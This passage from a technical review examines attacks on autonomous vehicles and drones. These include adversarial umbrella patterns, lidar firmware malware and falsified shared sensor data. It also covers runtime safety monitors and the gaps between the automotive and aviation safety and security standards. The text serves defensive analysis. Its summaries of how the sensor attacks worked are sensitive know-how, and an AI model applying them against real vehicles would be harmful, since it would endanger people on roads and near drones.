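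A monitor that remembered obstacles would be harder to blind once it had detected something, but a brief phantom obstacle would also stay in its memory, as the false altitude did in terrain warning systems. Memory would not help against the attack in the lidar road tests if it began before the car first detected the pedestrian.

Products with fewer checks can be easier targets. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked three consumer drones that use a camera to follow a person. A neural network draws a box around the person in the image, and the drone keeps its distance by keeping the box the same size. The team printed patterns on umbrellas that made the network draw a smaller box, so the drone flew closer to restore the box's size. An undersized printed marker also seems farther away than it is, but here the error comes from the network.

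Each drone flew ten times. One model crashed in six flights and another in eight. The third, a more advanced model, never crashed but came within 9 m of the person in six flights. Xie and colleagues suspect that it checks its tracking in a way the other two do not. Only one of their umbrella patterns worked on the commercial drones, which again suggests that such attacks do not always carry over from one system to another.

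A simple distance sensor that could stop the drones would probably have prevented most of the crashes, since they were moving towards a solid object in plain view. This is the strongest practical argument for a monitor, and it applies to attacks on learned perception as much as to accidents.

### False lidar data in a deployed vehicle

Hallyburton and Pajic tested the opposite case, in which the learned software is untouched and the sensor data are false. Their target was a tactical autonomous vehicle in use, running its production software with a lidar and cameras. The lidar's manufacturer helped them install malware in a test version of the sensor's firmware, which they activated with a light signal from about 30 m away.

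When the malware stopped the lidar's output, the vehicle made an emergency stop. When it added false people to the data, the vehicle tried to avoid them and eventually aborted its mission. When it removed a traffic barrel, the vehicle drove into the barrel, although the cameras had a clear view of it. The vehicle therefore responded cautiously to missing data but acted on false data that looked valid.

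Each result comes from one supervised demonstration, and the team did not examine how the software combines its sensors. The attack also required someone to get malware into the lidar first, so an outsider with only a laser could not have carried it out. But it shows what a production vehicle may do once its lidar data is wrong. It also exposes a gap in the defences that recognise a sensor's own echoes, because pulse fingerprinting checks the light that enters the lidar and this malware changed the data afterwards.

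Installing the malware is difficult, but one altered firmware image could affect every vehicle that uses the sensor. Hallyburton and Pajic recommend that the lidar prove to the vehicle's computer that it is running approved software. That check would not stop a malicious supplier who altered the software before the manufacturer approved it, so they also call for independent audits.

### How the two kinds of attack compare

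| | Patterns that fool learned perception | Jamming and false signals |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A place in the camera's view | Usually line of sight to the sensor, from a few metres for some lasers to hundreds of kilometres for satellite jamming |
| Reach | Every passing vehicle with the same weakness | One vehicle for an aimed laser, many aircraft for a satellite jammer |
| Knowledge | A similar network may be enough, but success on a given product is uncertain | Little for jamming, much more for a gradual takeover |
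| Visibility | The pattern stays where people can find it | People cannot see the signal, and it leaves no object behind |
| Repair | New training and a software update, with no proof against the next pattern | Often new hardware or satellite services, some with limits that engineers can calculate |

SoK reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception and found a similar divide. Attacks that need no inside knowledge mostly target cameras, while studies of lidar and radar usually assume that the attacker knows the system fully. This would make signal attacks less accessible, though by less than it seems, because an attacker can flood a lidar without knowing which software will process the points.

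The literature is also a poor guide to how often either kind of attack would succeed on the road. Most of the 48 studies relied on recorded data or simulation, and only some included physical tests. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss more than 70 per cent of objects but did not change how the complete system drove. Tracking and planning can compensate for missed detections. A geometric monitor with little memory is less able to do so, and an attack's success or failure against a learned driving system therefore does not show how it would affect a monitor.

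Visibility matters less than the table might suggest. Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people, and only 5.9 per cent found the umbrella's pattern suspicious. A person may not recognise a pattern as an attack even after seeing it every day, whereas a monitoring station can recognise strong jamming within minutes.

The difference in repair is more fundamental. A manufacturer can update a neural network across a whole fleet in days, but no one can show that the new version has no other weakness. Replacing a lidar takes years, but its designer can calculate how often a random pulse pair will match the code. If the weak link moves to signals, engineers will rarely be able to patch it, though they can sometimes calculate a limit on the risk.

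### A monitor that can only demand caution

Designers can limit the damage from a false reading by limiting what the monitor may do. If *u* is the speed that the main controller wants and *s* the speed that the monitor allows, the car drives at

min(*u*, *s*).

An attacker who controls *s* can raise it as high as they like, but the car will still go no faster than *u*. Such a monitor can only slow the car, so at worst a false reading removes its protection or stops the car.

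This advantage disappears if the monitor can steer or hand over to a fallback that needs a position, as with the drone that flew "back" along a false course. The advantage also weakens if the monitor receives information that can make it less cautious. The simulated car with Synergistic Simplex brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores obstacles farther to the side. If a false lane marking moved the boundary, an obstacle straight ahead could appear to be in the next lane. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* describes earlier tests in which patterns on the road made a lane-keeping system leave its lane before a driver could react.

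Bansal and colleagues assume that lane detection is correct, on the reasonable ground that a car without it would be unsafe anyway. They also calculate what happens if lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Let *f*₁ be the chance that the lane fault alone causes a system failure, *f*₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The probability of failure is *f*₁ for Perception Simplex and

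*f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

for Synergistic Simplex. With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, it is 20 per cent for Perception Simplex, 56 per cent for Synergistic Simplex and 92 per cent without any safety layer. The extra risk is a fair price for fewer needless stops if the two faults coincide only by chance. It is harder to justify against someone who can cause both.

One-sided authority still lets an attacker stop the machine. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) simulated an attack on cars that share sensor data by radio. False shared data made a car in the neighbouring lane appear to be in the victim's lane. The victim braked needlessly on 9 of 12 clear roads and lost on average about half its speed within a second. Its driving software was learned, but a monitor that accepted the same data could brake for the same reason.

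Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car is, since it may be on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. Hallyburton and Pajic class the emergency stop in their test as fail-safe because nothing collided. An attacker may want a military vehicle to stop within reach. Brat and Pai set a stricter standard, under which engineers must show that the fallback is safe from any state in which the monitor could trigger it. A full stop does not meet this standard everywhere on the road.

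Safety functions may also issue conflicting commands. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) simulated attacks on a widely used driver assistance system and found that its designers need to resolve conflicts between interventions. Braking, for example, reduces the tyre grip available for steering corrections.

Needless stops cancel out the monitor's benefit only if they are fairly dangerous or very frequent. With the earlier figures, a fleet that meets a million hazards would have about 100 failures without a monitor, and almost none with a monitor that attackers disable for a thousandth of the time. If one false stop in 50 caused an equally serious accident, attackers would have to cause 5,000 false stops to cancel out that benefit. For cars, this favours keeping the monitor and making its response gradual where possible. The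 case for a monitor is weaker for a machine that rarely meets hazards but is often within range of jammers.

### Five standards and the gap between them

Industry divides accidents and attacks between different standards, which often means different teams.

| Standard | Applies to | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | Hazards from systems that have no fault but whose sensors or algorithms are not good enough |
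| ISO/SAE 21434 | Road vehicles | Cybersecurity risks, from design to scrapping |
| UN R155 | Approval of new vehicle types | Manufacturers' management of cybersecurity |
| DO-326A | Aircraft | Unauthorised electronic interference that could affect safety |

A false lidar pulse can give the monitor the same wrong distance whether it comes from another car's lidar or from an attacker, but different standards apply. ISO 21448 covers interference from another car's lidar because the sensor has no fault but cannot cope with its surroundings. It leaves attacks to the security standards.

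Security standards differ in which attacks on signals they cover. UN R155 lists false satellite navigation messages as a threat, so carmakers have to consider them. DO-326A covers forged data but excludes electromagnetic jamming, so the aircraft's safety assessment has to treat a jammed receiver as a loss of function, whoever caused it.

The results are also hard to combine. For the most critical functions, ISO 26262 sets a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. Under ISO/SAE 21434, analysts instead rate how feasible an attack is, from very low to high. One of its methods bases the rating on the time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment the attacker needs. No rule converts a "low" rating into the share *a* in the joint-failure calculation. A safety team can therefore report one failure in a billion and a security team low feasibility without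 anyone calculating the combined risk.

Even the ratings can be too optimistic. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) simulated an attacker who had no model of the vehicle and could only watch its normal data traffic. The attacker estimated, to within about 1 per cent, how large the residuals normally become. The attack requires access to a channel inside the vehicle, but the result suggests that keeping a detector's design secret adds little protection.

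### Who must show that the bound holds under attack

Each party tends to pass responsibility for sound sensor data to another. The error a lidar manufacturer states covers noise and normal use. Bansal and colleagues leave sensor failures to others. Brat and Pai note that ASTM F3269-21, the industry standard for runtime assurance in aircraft, requires a component called the input manager to supply the monitor with assured data, but someone still has to provide that assurance. Brat and Pai count RAIM as a form of runtime assurance, but a consistent set of false ranges passes its test.

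Hallyburton and Pajic criticise ISO/SAE 21434 and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, for relying on suppliers to certify themselves. Once a lidar is in a vehicle, it gets little independent review. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), practitioners said that companies use different criteria for security tests, so outsiders cannot compare their results objectively.

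The vehicle manufacturer is best placed to make the final argument, because only it knows which error the monitor can tolerate and what the fallback needs. But it needs evidence from the sensor's supplier, who knows how the receiver reacts to foreign signals. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) proposes a rule for when a risk assessment should require a demonstration rather than an expert's judgement. The rule would have required evidence in each of ten published studies of successful attacks on vehicle hardware. Regulators could apply a similar rule to any sensor that a monitor's guarantee depends on.

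No supplier can promise that a lidar or receiver will always give a correct reading under attack. A supplier could more realistically promise that, against a stated class of attacker, either the error stays below *e* or the sensor signals within a time *t* that it is unusable. The monitor's designer can allow for these limits in the design. For the car at 60 km/h in the first section, a *t* of half a second adds 8.3 m of travel, so the monitor would have to brake at a measured distance of about 32 m instead of 23.5 m.
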